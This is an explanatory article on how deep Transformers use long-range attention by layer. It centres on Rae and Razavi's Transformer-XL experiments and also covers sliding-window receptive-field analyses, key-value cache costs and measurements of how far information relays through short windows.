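# Long-range attention by layer in deep Transformers: where distant context is used and how this is measured

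## Attention, layers and the question of where long-range links are made

A Transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In every layer, a mechanism called attention can carry information to the current position from any earlier one, even one two thousand words back. Not every layer has to use this full range. Researchers studying long-range attention try to determine which layers do, and which could attend only to nearby text without hurting the model's performance.

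Rae and Razavi (2020) put the question most plainly in *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?*, asking whether a model could predict text equally well if most of its layers used short-range attention. The answer matters for how much memory a model needs as well as for understanding how it works, because a model that can attend to distant text at every layer must also store information about that text at every layer.

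### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in many of the early experiments, single characters. It is trained on next-token prediction, which means giving a probability to every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens in turn. To generate text, the model picks a token, appends it and predicts again.

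Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both read the vector at a position and add their output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far, and what one layer adds stays unless a later layer deletes it. This gives some reason to doubt that every layer needs to attend to distant tokens, since a fact fetched from a distant page at layer 5 can still be available at layer 20.

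The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel, each with its own weighting of the earlier positions. At every position a head multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query represents what would be useful at the current position, the key represents what a position has to offer, and the value is the content that the head passes on when query and key match. Xiao and Zhu (2023), in *Introduction to Transformers*, write the whole operation as

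Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each row of Q, K and V belongs to one position, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of positions. Softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. For instance, scores of 4, 1 and 1 become weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The head's output for each position is the weighted average of the values. In a language model, a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so each position can use only itself and earlier positions.

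This formula does not include distance, so a token 3,000 positions back is as easy to reach as the previous one. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, gave this as a reason for the design, arguing that a link between two positions is easier to learn when a signal takes fewer steps between them. The formula also ignores word order, so designers have to supply order separately, through position encoding. The original Transformer added a pattern of sines and cosines to each token vector. Many current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys so that their score depends on how far apart the tokens are, and some models have layers with no explicit position encoding (NoPE).

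### Windows, caches and the price of distance

In full attention, each position can attend to every earlier position, while sliding-window attention limits it to a fixed number of the most recent ones. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that, for a text of T tokens, full attention computes on the order of T² scores and attention with a window of W positions computes about TW. With 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, that is 10 billion scores versus 100 million. A sliding-window layer cannot retrieve information directly from outside its window, but the layers below can pass that information along in steps. Hybrid models use full attention in some layers and a mechanism that needs less computation in the rest. Google's Gemma 3, for example, has five layers with a 1,024-token window for every layer with full attention.

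Storage is the other cost. A model answers a request in two phases: in prefill it processes the whole prompt, many tokens at once, and in decode it produces the answer one token at a time. To avoid recomputing the past at every step of decode, each layer keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, put the size of this cache at

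2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 covers keys and values. A model of the Llama-3.1-70B type has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, at 2 bytes each. A single request of 128K tokens then takes about 40 GiB, and with full attention the model reads through all of it for every token it generates. Per layer this comes to half a GiB. A layer with a 1,024-token window would need 4 MiB, less than a hundredth as much, provided that the software really discards the older entries.

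### Transformer-XL's memory

The first experiments in this line of research used an older model in which the same computational demands took a slightly different form. Before 2019, researchers commonly trained Transformers on text cut into separate segments of a few hundred characters. No information crossed from one segment to the next, so the first characters of each segment had almost no context. *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) removed this barrier by storing activations, the vectors that each layer computed for earlier text. For each new segment, a layer forms queries only for the new positions, but keys and values for both the new and the stored positions. Later positions can read the stored vectors, but gradients do not pass through them during training.

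Reusing old vectors would have made the original position encoding ambiguous, because the fifth token of the old segment and the fifth token of the new one would carry the same position signal. Dai and colleagues therefore encoded only the distance between query and key, and put it into the attention score at every layer. This also let the model use a longer memory after training than during it. Their largest character-level model had an attention length of 784 in training and 3,800 in evaluation.

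If a segment has n positions and the memory holds m, each attention head in a layer compares n queries with n + m keys, producing n(n + m) scores. Processing all n + m positions afresh would produce (n + m)² scores. Rae and Razavi trained with n = 384 and m = 2,304, which gives about 1.0 million scores per head instead of 7.2 million. They call a memory of thousands of positions long-range and one of 128 short-range. With a short-range memory, the count falls to about 0.2 million.

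The memory is also bulky. Rae and Razavi worked out its size for the large model of Dai and colleagues:

24 layers × 3,800 positions × 1,024 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 356 MB

A megabyte here is 1,048,576 bytes. The average article in the data takes up about 8 KB, so the state is about 45,000 times the size of the text it helps to predict. Each stored character takes up one byte on disk and 96 KB in the state. Most of that increase comes from the width of the vectors, but keeping a separate record at every layer contributes a factor of 24, which could be reduced by keeping records at fewer layers.

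### How prediction is scored

Testing whether a layer can do without long-range attention requires a measure of how well the model predicts text. The basic measure is negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 scores 0, and smaller probabilities score higher. Bits per character is the average of this quantity over the characters of a text, with logarithms to base 2. A model that gave every correct character a probability of one half would score 1. Perplexity, the usual measure for words, is the base of the logarithm raised to the power of the average negative log-likelihood. A perplexity of 18 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely words. Lower is better for all three measures.

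Three collections of Wikipedia text recur in the early work. Enwik8 is 100 million bytes of unprocessed Wikipedia. Text8 is 100 million characters of Wikipedia text containing only the lowercase letters a to z and spaces. WikiText-103 has 103 million words of training text from 28,000 articles, which average 3,600 words and so are long enough to contain distant links. Transformer-XL scored 0.99 bits per character on enwik8, 1.08 on text8 and a perplexity of 18.3 on WikiText-103. Random guessing among text8's 27 symbols would score about 4.75 bits per character.

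A model could lose every distant link and averages of this sort might change only a little, because most tokens are predictable from the last few words or not at all. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) therefore also reports perplexity on only the tokens that benefit from distant context. To find them, a reference model scores each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only a local chunk. A token counts if its negative log-likelihood falls by more than 2, to below 2, when the full text is available. With natural logarithms, a drop of more than 2 means the distant text made the correct token more than seven times as probable.

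### Near and distant links in one passage

Suppose a story begins like this:

> The ferry put in at Stromness a little after noon, and the harbour master, a stooped man named Marwick, came down to take the ropes.

A thousand words follow about a storm and a missing crate, without any mention of the harbour master. Then:

> The constable asked who had signed for it. Nobody spoke. At last, from the back of the room, M

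A character-level model can predict most of the second passage from short-range dependencies. Ten or twenty characters of context are enough to tell that the letter after "the back of the roo" is almost certainly "m". The letter after the final "M" is harder to predict. From the last few hundred characters alone, "Mr", "Mary" and "My" are all reasonable guesses. The evidence for "Marwick" is about 6,000 characters back, beyond even a memory of 3,800 characters. This is a long-range dependency, a statistical link to something hundreds or thousands of tokens earlier that helps to predict the next token. Such links are common enough to matter. Dai and colleagues estimated that, on the hardest tenth of predictions, Transformer-XL kept improving with added context up to about 900 words.

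To find the earlier mention of Marwick, a head's query at the final "M" has to match a key at that mention, so the vector there must already represent a person's name and not just the letter "k". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a head at layer 3 can read earlier tokens only as far as the network has processed them by that depth. In the lowest layer, then, a search over 6,000 characters is a search over single letters, several hundred of which are the same. This leads to Rae and Razavi's hypothesis that a model does better to build short-range structure first, combining characters into words and names, and to attend to distant text afterwards.

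The argument is plausible, but it supports conclusions about the lowest layers more firmly than about the rest. It does not establish how many layers the assembly takes, and models whose tokens are whole words or large pieces of words may need fewer because part of that work is already done. Fetching distant information before the last layer also has an advantage, since later layers can then process it. If the answer depends on combining two distant facts, the model has to fetch at least one of them early enough to leave layers for combining them. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with long-range attention in late layers, in middle layers, or at intervals throughout. Different studies have favoured each of these, and some have favoured early layers.

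### Four kinds of evidence

Some of that disagreement may arise because the experiments measure different things. Rae and Razavi gave chosen layers a short-range memory and then trained the model from scratch, which tests whether a network can learn to do without long-range memory in those layers. The other layers can adapt during training, which helps anyone who wants to build a more efficient model. But because they can adapt, a good score does not show that an unrestricted model makes no use of distant context in the chosen layers.

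One can also leave the choice to training. In *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) gave each head an adjustable attention span, the number of positions it may look back, and added a penalty to the training loss that grows with the span. Heads keep a long span only where it lowers the prediction loss by more than it raises the penalty. The experimenter does not have to guess at arrangements in advance, but the learned spans depend on the size of the penalty they set.

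A third approach takes a finished model and changes which tokens its layers can attend to, with no further training. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation*, a paper largely produced by an automated research system, limited all 36 layers of a model to a short window during prefill. They then restored full attention to one layer at a time and recorded how far the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer fell. This measures how much a particular trained model relies on long-range attention at a given layer. It can overstate how much the architecture needs, since the model was not trained further to adapt to the short window. The measurement also covers only prefill, because every layer kept full attention during decode.

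Tracing examines a model without changing it. The simplest way is to look at the attention weights. Sukhbaatar and colleagues plotted two heads of an ordinary Transformer and found that one concentrated on recent characters while the other spread its weight evenly over the whole context. More elaborate versions follow what a component writes into the residual stream to the components that read it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) does this for heads and individual neurons but does not take distance into account. Tracing comes closest to describing what an unrestricted model does. However, attention to a distant token does not show that the token affects the prediction, because what the head writes may make no difference. Tang and colleagues met a practical version of this problem when choosing which layers should have full attention. The model answered far fewer questions correctly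 when they chose by attention patterns than when they chose by measured loss.

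## How far information travels through a stack of short windows

A layer with a short window can still use information about distant text, because lower layers have already added information from earlier positions to the vectors inside that window. In the first layer, each position attends only to the tokens in its own window. In the second, it attends to positions that have each done the same, so it can receive information from almost two windows back. Each further layer adds almost another window, so in principle a deep enough stack could cover any distance without long-range attention. The interpretation of every experiment that shortens the attention of some layers depends on how well this works in practice.

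### Nominal reach

Suppose each position can attend to W positions, counting itself. One layer can then move information forward by at most W − 1 positions. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, write R for the greatest distance from which a position can receive anything, and build it up layer by layer:

R₀ = 0, Rₗ₊₁ = Rₗ + (W − 1), so after L layers R = L(W − 1)

This is the nominal reach, usually rounded to L × W, as in *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026). Mistral 7B, a 2023 model with 32 layers and a window of 4,096, has a nominal reach of about 131,000 tokens. The Compressive Transformer's range was computed similarly, with compressed memories counted at their original length. The relay depends on overlapping windows. Block attention cuts the text into separate blocks, so no information passes between them, however many layers there are.

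Nominal reach only establishes that a path exists. The effective receptive field, the set of positions that noticeably influence the output, can be far smaller.

### Dilution

Guangxuan Xiao of MIT argued in 2025 that the effective receptive field of L stacked layers with window W is smaller than L × W by a factor of about L. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, a one-sentence summary of the argument, puts it at order W whatever the depth. The reading notes *what i've been reading* (2025) set out the argument's two parts in some detail.

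The first part leaves out residual connections and assumes that every position spreads its attention evenly over its window. Let Pₗ(d) be the share of a layer-l vector that comes from the token d positions back. Each layer averages the W vectors in its window, so

Pₗ(d) = (1/W) × [Pₗ₋₁(d) + Pₗ₋₁(d − 1) + … + Pₗ₋₁(d − W + 1)]

This is the equation of a random walk. At each layer the walker steps back by a random number of positions between 0 and W − 1, and P gives the probability of each total distance after L steps. A sum of many independent steps approaches a bell curve, here with

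mean = L(W − 1)/2 and standard deviation = √(L(W² − 1)/12) ≈ 0.29 W√L

Xiao takes two standard deviations, 0.58 W√L, as the effective range, which grows only with the square root of depth.

That last step needs a correction for language models, because the standard deviation measures how widely the influence is spread around its mean, and in a causal model the mean moves back by half a window per layer. *SoLA-Vision* (2026) applies the same argument to image models, where attention extends equally in both directions, so the steps cancel on average and the spread is the range. In a causal language model with 24 layers, where each position attends to itself and the 128 positions before it, the average offset is 1,536 positions, with a standard deviation of about 182. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that with sliding windows and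 no residual path, all influence converges on the first token of the text as depth grows.

So averaging alone does not confine a model to recent text, but it does mix each token's information with that of many others. In the 24-layer example, even the most influential token contributes only about 0.2% of the final vector. A name 1,500 characters back would reach the top layer mixed with several hundred neighbouring tokens.

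### Decay along the residual path

The second part of the argument brings the residual connections back. Since normalization keeps the sum from growing, Xiao models each layer's addition to the residual stream as a weighted average:

new vector = α × old vector + (1 − α) × attention output

Here α is the weight on the residual path, which Xiao takes to be between 0.9 and 0.99. The random walker now stays put at most layers, and steps back only with probability 1 − α. Covering a distance d takes at least d/W steps, and each step costs a factor of 1 − α, so

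P(d) ≤ C × (1 − α)^(d/W)

for some constant C. Ignoring C, the influence falls to 1% at a distance of

W × ln(100) / ln(1/(1 − α))

This gives 2W for α = 0.9 and about 1.5W for α = 0.95. The formula no longer includes depth. *LT2* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times. Its main text presents looping as a way to extend the receptive field by one window per pass, while its appendix concludes that further passes do not extend the effective horizon.

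C still depends on depth, because a walker that makes k steps in L layers can make them at many combinations of layers, and the number of combinations grows quickly with L. The average offset is (1 − α) × L × (W − 1)/2, which still grows in proportion to depth, though more slowly than before. "Order W" is a fair description of stacks with a few dozen layers and a heavy residual path, but not of arbitrarily deep ones.

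### A worked example

Rae and Razavi's long-range memory covered 2,304 positions and their short-range memory 128. Could 24 layers of short-range memory together do the work of a single long one? The nominal reach is 24 × 128 = 3,072, so a path exists. (A Transformer-XL layer also attends to earlier positions in the current segment, so its real steps can be longer than in this simplified version.)

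Getting back 2,304 positions takes at least 2,304 / 128 = 18 steps of full length. Suppose each layer puts a tenth of its weight on attention and the rest on the residual path. The number of steps then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of 18 or more in 24 layers is the sum, for k from 18 to 24, of

(ways to choose k layers out of 24) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁴⁻ᵏ

The first term dominates the sum. There are 134,596 ways to choose 18 layers, so this term is 134,596 × 10⁻¹⁸ × 0.53, or about 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The whole sum is about 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. This overestimates the probability, because it counts every walk with at least 18 steps as a success, although the average step is only 64 positions long.

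The typical walk makes 2.4 steps and ends about 154 positions back. Roughly 99% of the weight lies within about 470 positions, which is less than four windows. This distance is more than the 2W from the formula, because of the combinations included in C, but far less than 2,304. The stack would need 360 layers to bring the average offset to 2,304.

The answer depends heavily on the residual weight. If each layer divided its weight equally between attention and the residual path, the chance of a walk taking 18 or more steps would be about 1 in 90. With no residual path, about 6 walks in a million would reach back at least 2,304 positions. This second figure accounts for the actual length of each step, not just the number of steps.

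### How realistic the assumptions are

The available evidence roughly supports Xiao's choice of residual weight. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) estimated how much of each layer's output comes from other positions, in models such as BERT that read text in both directions. The average was about 16 to 19%, with 15% in BERT-large and 37% in the much shallower BERT-tiny. At 19%, the chance in the worked example rises to about 4 in a billion, which is still negligible.

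Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested a similar random-walk model on ten pretrained language models with full attention. They measured the attention share at each layer, used it to predict how much each input position should influence the output, and compared the prediction with the influence measured by differentiating the output with respect to each token. The average error was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.60 when they fixed the attention share at one half and 0.62 when they left out the residual path. They also scaled the attention outputs up or down by a fifth. The model predicted the direction of the change in influence in all 24 comparisons, but the changes were generally smaller than predicted. These results are good evidence that residual weight governs how far back average influence extends.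 They also count against using a single fixed α, since the measured shares differ between layers and the measured influence often has a second peak at the very start of the text.

The weaker assumption in the decay formula is that attention is uniform. Softmax can put nearly all of a head's weight on one position, and *InfoFlow* (2026) treats retrieving the top-scoring position as one of the basic ways Transformers move information. If every head in a chain put 0.91 of its weight on the right position, 0.91¹⁸, or about 18%, of the signal would survive 18 steps of attention. The residual factor need not block the signal either, since a later layer can learn to pick out the direction of a small component in the residual stream and amplify it. The decay formula therefore describes the influence of an average token in a network that has not learned to relay information, and does not limit how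 much a trained network could relay from a useful token.

A relay has another limitation that the formulas leave out. A full-attention head can search the distant context once the query is known. At "from the back of the room, M", for example, it can attend to earlier names beginning with M. In a relay, the positions in between must have passed "Marwick" along before there was any sign that it would be needed, together with everything else that might matter later. All of this has to fit into fixed-width vectors that are also used to predict each position's own next token.

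### Measurements

Two studies from 2026 measured how far such relays actually carry, and at first sight they disagree.

Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, hid a five-digit key in repetitive filler and asked Mistral 7B, which has a 4,096-token window, for the key at the end. In a series of prompts that varied the distance, the model gave the key in all 72 trials where it lay within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 where it lay 4,098 or more tokens back. When they switched the window off, the same weights found the key at every tested distance in prompts of 8,000 tokens, so the window mask had caused the failures. On this task, the model's nominal reach of 131,000 tokens did not let it retrieve the key from beyond the first window.

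DeLise and Cromelin found that models can still use some information from text that has left the window. They gave five models a rolling cache of 512 tokens, so that each stored vector had been computed while older text was still available. The models then had to pick a secret code from four candidate tokens, where guessing would score 25%. Just after the code had left the cache, accuracy was 97% for Mistral 7B, 100% for Meta's Muse Glimmer and 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 32% and 47% for two small Qwen models. In another experiment, the code lay 32 to 256 tokens beyond the cache. When the instruction identifying the code came less than a window before it, Glimmer averaged 95% and Mistral 54%. With a window or more between instruction and code, Glimmer averaged 63% and Mistral 40%, and the other three models were close to chance.

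The tasks explain at least part of the difference. A faint trace can be enough to favour one token out of four but not to reproduce five digits in order. *Stacking SWA Notes*, a short summary of Xiao's post, says that how much influence is enough depends on the task. The studies also used different windows and different versions of Mistral, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. Their findings on distance are compatible, however. The furthest code in the second study was about one and a half windows from the end of the prompt, and neither study found a relay working over many windows. Both models that relayed well were originally designed with sliding windows, which suggests that training may teach models to relay information, but DeLise and Cromelin note that the models differ in many other ways.

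### Fetching, storing and using

All this changes what an experiment with shortened attention can show, because a model can fetch, store and use distant information at three different depths. A layer fetches the information when one of its heads attends directly to a distant position and copies something from it. The residual stream then stores the information, as do the keys and values that higher layers compute from that stream. A layer uses the information when it affects what the layer computes and, through that, the prediction. In the Marwick example, a head at layer 12 might fetch the name, layers 13 to 19 might carry it unchanged, and layer 20 might use it to predict that the next letter is "a".

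In that case, limiting attention to a window of 128 would do harm at layer 12, which only brings in the name, but not at layer 20, where the name is used. Shortening a layer's attention therefore tests only whether the model needs that layer to retrieve distant information, not whether the layer uses information retrieved earlier.

Model designers rely on this distinction. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a hybrid model with full attention in its first layer and again after every three sliding-window layers, so the input to each short-window layer already contains information from the whole preceding text. The short-window layers can combine distant facts and pass them to nearby positions, even though they attend only to nearby tokens. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) applies the same reasoning to narrow the window progressively in higher layers,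 arguing that lower layers have already carried the content of early tokens forward.

Experiments on fetching are informative because short windows relay information poorly. They mostly cannot pass a name along over 18 steps, so in a model with a single long-range layer, information from many windows back must have come through that layer. The inference is less secure at one or two windows, where DeLise and Cromelin found that a good deal can leak through, so a careful test places the evidence much further back. Finding where a model stores or uses what it fetched takes a different kind of intervention, such as altering the stored vectors at a chosen depth and observing whether the prediction changes.

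## Removing long-range memory from chosen layers

A chain of short attention windows carries little information from distant text, so a layer without long-range memory mostly loses the ability to retrieve that text. Rae and Razavi removed long-range memory from chosen layers of Transformer-XL, trained a new model for each arrangement, and compared how well the models predicted text. A 24-layer model with four long-range memories did almost as well as one with 24, unless the four were all in the lowest layers or all in the middle.

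### The intervention

In an ordinary Transformer-XL, every layer has a memory of the same length. Rae and Razavi varied that length from layer to layer but otherwise kept the set-up of Dai and colleagues. Their enwik8 model had 24 layers and processed text in segments of 384 characters. In training, a long-range memory held the activations for the previous 2,304 characters (six segments). For the final test they extended it to 6,000, which they chose by trying several lengths on the validation set. A short-range memory held 128 positions in both training and testing.

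A memory adds no parameters, because a layer applies the same key and value matrices to every stored vector. All the enwik8 models therefore had 277 million parameters, so a bad score cannot be due to a smaller network.

The figure of 128 comes partly from the hardware. The experiments ran on Google's TPUv3 chips, which multiply matrices in blocks of 128 by 128 and pad anything smaller up to that size, so a memory of 50 positions would have saved no time. A memory of zero would have saved time, but the first character of each segment would have had nothing before it to attend to in that layer.

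Rae and Razavi gave 24-layer models 24, 12, 4, 1 or 0 long-range memories. They placed the memories in the first layers, the last layers, or layers at equal intervals, which they call interleaved. With four memories, interleaving puts one in every block of six layers. They later added a model with four memories in the middle layers.

A short-range layer can reach further back than its memory, because it also attends to earlier characters in the current segment. During training, the first character of a segment could attend 128 positions back in a short-range layer and the last could attend 511 back, for an average of about 320. The average in a long-range layer was about 2,500, so the experiment compares a reach of roughly 55 words with one of roughly 430. Even the model with no long-range memory had a sentence or two of direct context in every layer.

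### Results on characters

Rae and Razavi tracked the models on the first 500,000 characters of the enwik8 validation set. These are the best scores, in bits per character:

| Long-range memories | Position | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | every layer | 1.058 |
| 12 | upper half | 1.059 |
| 12 | interleaved | 1.062 |
| 1 | last layer | 1.069 |
| 12 | lower half | 1.072 |
| 1 | first layer | 1.107 |

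The best and worst scores differ by 0.049. Moving a single long-range memory from the first layer to the last improves the score by 0.038, more than three quarters of that difference. Removing the lower 12 of the 24 memories barely worsens the score.

Rae and Razavi were surprised that a model with twelve long-range memories in its lower half scored 0.003 worse than a model with one in its last layer. That gap is too small to show that the lower-half model is worse, but even a tie would be surprising, since that model has twelve times as many layers that can fetch distant text.

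The test scores follow the same pattern as those in the table, although the two sets are not comparable because they come from different text. The full model scored 0.9846 bits per character. Models with 12 long-range memories matched it or did slightly better. With four long-range memories, the score was 0.9916 when they were interleaved and about 1.01 when they were in the middle layers.

Differences in the third decimal place are hard to judge by eye. Rae and Razavi plotted perplexity per word next to bits per character, and the two scales are related by

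perplexity per word ≈ 2^(5.84 × bits per character)

where 5.84 is the average number of characters per word. The full model's perplexity is then about 54. Shortening 20 of the 24 memories raises it by 3% if the remaining four are interleaved, and by 11% if they are in the middle.

The good arrangements all have at least one long-range memory in the top six layers. The lower-half, first-layer and middle arrangements have none there. This pattern fits the results better than a rule that putting memories in later layers is always better, because the interleaved model does well with three of its four long-range memories in the lower 18 layers.

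### Results on words

Rae and Razavi also tested an 18-layer model with 257 million parameters on WikiText-103, using whole words as tokens. They kept long-range memory in three layers, again one sixth of the total. The baseline, with long-range memory in all 18 layers, had a perplexity of 18.3, the same as Dai and colleagues had published. With only three long-range memories, perplexity was 18.4 when they were interleaved through the network, 18.6 when they were in the last layers, and 20.1 when they were in the first layers.

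So on both datasets, putting the only long-range memories in the lowest layers works badly. Whether it was better to put them in the top layers or at intervals differed between the two. With 12 memories on enwik8, the upper half was better than interleaving by 0.003 bits per character, while with three on WikiText-103, interleaving was better by 0.2 points of perplexity.

### How much of this could be chance

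Each score comes from a single training run. Rae and Razavi write that they could not repeat runs with different random seeds, but that in their experience language models train consistently.

In *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers*, Press, Smith and Levy (2019) trained one 16-layer Transformer on WikiText-103 five times, changing only the seed. The mean test perplexity was 18.63 ± 0.26, and development perplexity ranged from 18.25 to 19.13. Their model was different, so this is only a rough guide to how much the scores here would vary between runs, but it suggests that 18.3, 18.4 and 18.6 could easily be the same result. It also suggests that the 20.1 for the first three layers is a real difference, since it is 1.5 above the next worst score.

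Rae, Potapenko and colleagues (2019), in *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling*, improved their Transformer-XL baseline on enwik8 from 0.995 to 0.984 by updating the parameters less often late in training. This gain of 0.011 came from the training schedule alone, and it is the closest available comparison for judging the smaller difference of 0.007 between models with 24 long-range memories and models with four. The gain is not random noise, and a schedule shared by all the models would affect them all. But a schedule that suited one arrangement slightly better could produce a gap of 0.007.

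Arrangements that differ by only a few thousandths therefore cannot safely be ranked. The larger gaps, 0.038 between the last layer and the first and about 0.018 between four interleaved memories and four in the middle, are less likely to be due to chance.

### What the shorter memories save

Rae and Razavi measured the cost of training the 24-layer model with different numbers of long-range memories:

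| Long-range memories | Time per token (microseconds) | Peak activation memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 405 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 273 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 191 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 155 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 143 | 0.20 |

Training time grows almost linearly with the number of long-range memories, at 143 microseconds plus about 11 for each one. Reducing the number from 24 to four makes training 2.1 times faster. The number of attention scores falls by a larger factor, from 24.8 million to 8.1 million per head for each segment, but the feed-forward parts need as much computation as before.

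Shortening the first 12 memories reduces peak memory use by only 0.6 GB, while shortening the next eight reduces it by another 1.7 GB. Shortening only half of the memories therefore cuts training time by a third but peak memory use by less than a fifth. Rae and Razavi do not explain why the memory savings are uneven.

The abstract speaks of "6X fewer long range memories", which is a count of layers, 4 instead of 24. The number of stored vectors falls by a little less, because the other 20 layers still keep 128 each. With the test-time lengths,

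24 × 6,000 = 144,000 vectors

4 × 6,000 + 20 × 128 = 26,560 vectors

which is about 5.4 times fewer. With the training lengths the factor is 4.7. At 1,024 numbers per vector and 4 bytes per number, the test-time state shrinks from about 563 MB to 104 MB. That is still enormous next to the recurrent networks that came before Transformers, for which Rae and Razavi give typical state sizes of 4 to 64 KB.

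### How short the short memories should be

In a further experiment, Rae and Razavi kept four interleaved long-range memories fixed and varied the length of the other 20, trying 20 values from 32 to 2,048. Below 128, predictions got worse with no gain in speed. The best length was around 512, with 0.974 bits per character. Beyond that, the model became slower and less accurate.

They conclude that limiting attention can make a model better as well as faster, and compare the 0.974 with a Transformer-XL baseline of 0.99, roughly the score Dai and colleagues published. Their own full model scored 0.985, so the fair comparison gives a gain of 0.011, not 0.016. That gain is still larger than the loss from shortening 20 memories to 128, and it brings a plain Transformer-XL level with the 0.97 that Rae and colleagues had reached by compressing old memories.

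The score of 0.974 looks somewhat better than it is because it is the best of twenty on the test set, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. The abstract credits the improvement to shorter attention "in lower layers", but the 20 shortened layers in this experiment were spread through the whole stack, including most of the upper ones.

The softmax is one possible reason a model would do better with less to attend to. Suppose a head has one useful position, and every other position scores 7 points lower. Each of the others then gets e⁻⁷, or about 0.0009, of the useful position's weight. The useful position keeps 68% of the total weight when there are 512 others, but only 15% when there are 6,000. A head can learn to separate its scores more sharply, but a shorter memory makes this less necessary.

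Overfitting is another possible explanation. The enwik8 training set has 90 million characters, about a third as many as the model has parameters, and training went through it more than ten times. A network that can attend to less has fewer accidental patterns to memorise. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but if overfitting is the main reason, the advantage should shrink with more data.

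In the sweep, a model with four long-range memories was slightly worse than the full model when its short layers had 128 positions, but better when they had 512. The small loss in the main experiment therefore probably arose because some layers needed a few hundred characters of context and had only 128. It is weak evidence that those layers needed thousands. The sweep covered only the interleaved arrangement, so it is unknown whether longer short-range memories would also recover the loss in the middle arrangement.

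### Does local structure have to come first?

Rae and Razavi explain the pattern with the hypothesis that a network should build local structure before it searches distant text. A year earlier, Rae and colleagues had suggested the opposite design for future work, with long-range memory in shallow layers and short-range memory in deep ones.

The explanation fits the first layer very well, since a head there can match only single letters. *When Attention Meets Fast Recurrence* (2021) gives partly independent support from a different architecture, SRU++, which combines attention with recurrence, a running state that each layer updates from token to token. On enwik8, a single attention layer did worst at the bottom of the stack, and attention in high layers did slightly better than attention at even intervals. The paper also concludes that a network should learn local features first, but it attributes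 the very first layer's failure to missing information about position. That cannot be the cause in Transformer-XL, which puts distance into the attention score at every layer.

Spelling alone does not explain why long-range memory helps less in the first layers, because the same thing happens in a model that receives whole words. On WikiText-103, perplexity was 8% higher with the three long-range memories in the first layers than in the last. On enwik8, the corresponding penalty was about 17% with one memory and 5% with twelve. The different numbers of memories rule out an exact comparison, but the penalty on words is clearly not negligible. "Local structure" must therefore include more than spelling. A word such as "bank" or "Washington" has to be read with its neighbours before a search for earlier mentions is very useful, and Rae and Razavi do mention phrases as well as words.

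In a 24-layer network, four long-range memories around layer 12 did clearly worse than four at the top, and twelve in the lower half did no better than one in the last layer. By layer 12, the network has presumably worked out which letters form a name. If it needed only that to use long-range memory, the middle placement should have done about as well as the top one. Either assembling letters into names takes more than half of the network, or the upper layers need long-range attention for some further reason.

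Long-range memory may help in the higher layers because the queries there can be more specific. Near the top of the stack, the vector at the current position should already represent a short list of likely next characters. After "from the back of the room, M", a head there could search the earlier text for whatever would decide between "Mr", "Mary" and "Marwick". A head in a middle layer would have to search before the alternatives were clear. This explanation is a guess, and Rae and Razavi claim only that some long-range memory in the higher layers brings a significant benefit.

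Rae and Razavi's design could not show why low layers might fail to use distant text, because in Transformer-XL a layer's queries and the stored vectors it attends to have been processed by the same number of layers. In layer 3, for example, both have passed through two layers, so if a head there fails, either the query or the stored vectors could be the reason. Fan and colleagues (2020), whose work Rae and Razavi discuss for its savings in storage, built a Transformer in which all layers attend to one shared memory that mixes the outputs of every layer. Varying the range of attention by layer in such a model would show whether low layers can use distant text once that text is well processed.

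These results do not show that attention itself matters less in the lower layers. Press and colleagues shuffled the attention and feed-forward parts of a Transformer at random and found that the better models tended to have more attention in the bottom half. They do not explain why. The two sets of results are compatible if the lower layers use attention heavily for nearby text, as Rae and Razavi's explanation would predict.

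### Limits of training from scratch

Layers can change roles during training, so the good scores are weak evidence of which layers use distant context in an ordinary Transformer-XL. A model with long-range memory only in layer 24 has to retrieve all distant context there, but an unrestricted model might retrieve much of it in the middle layers, even though the model with long-range memory only in those layers did poorly.

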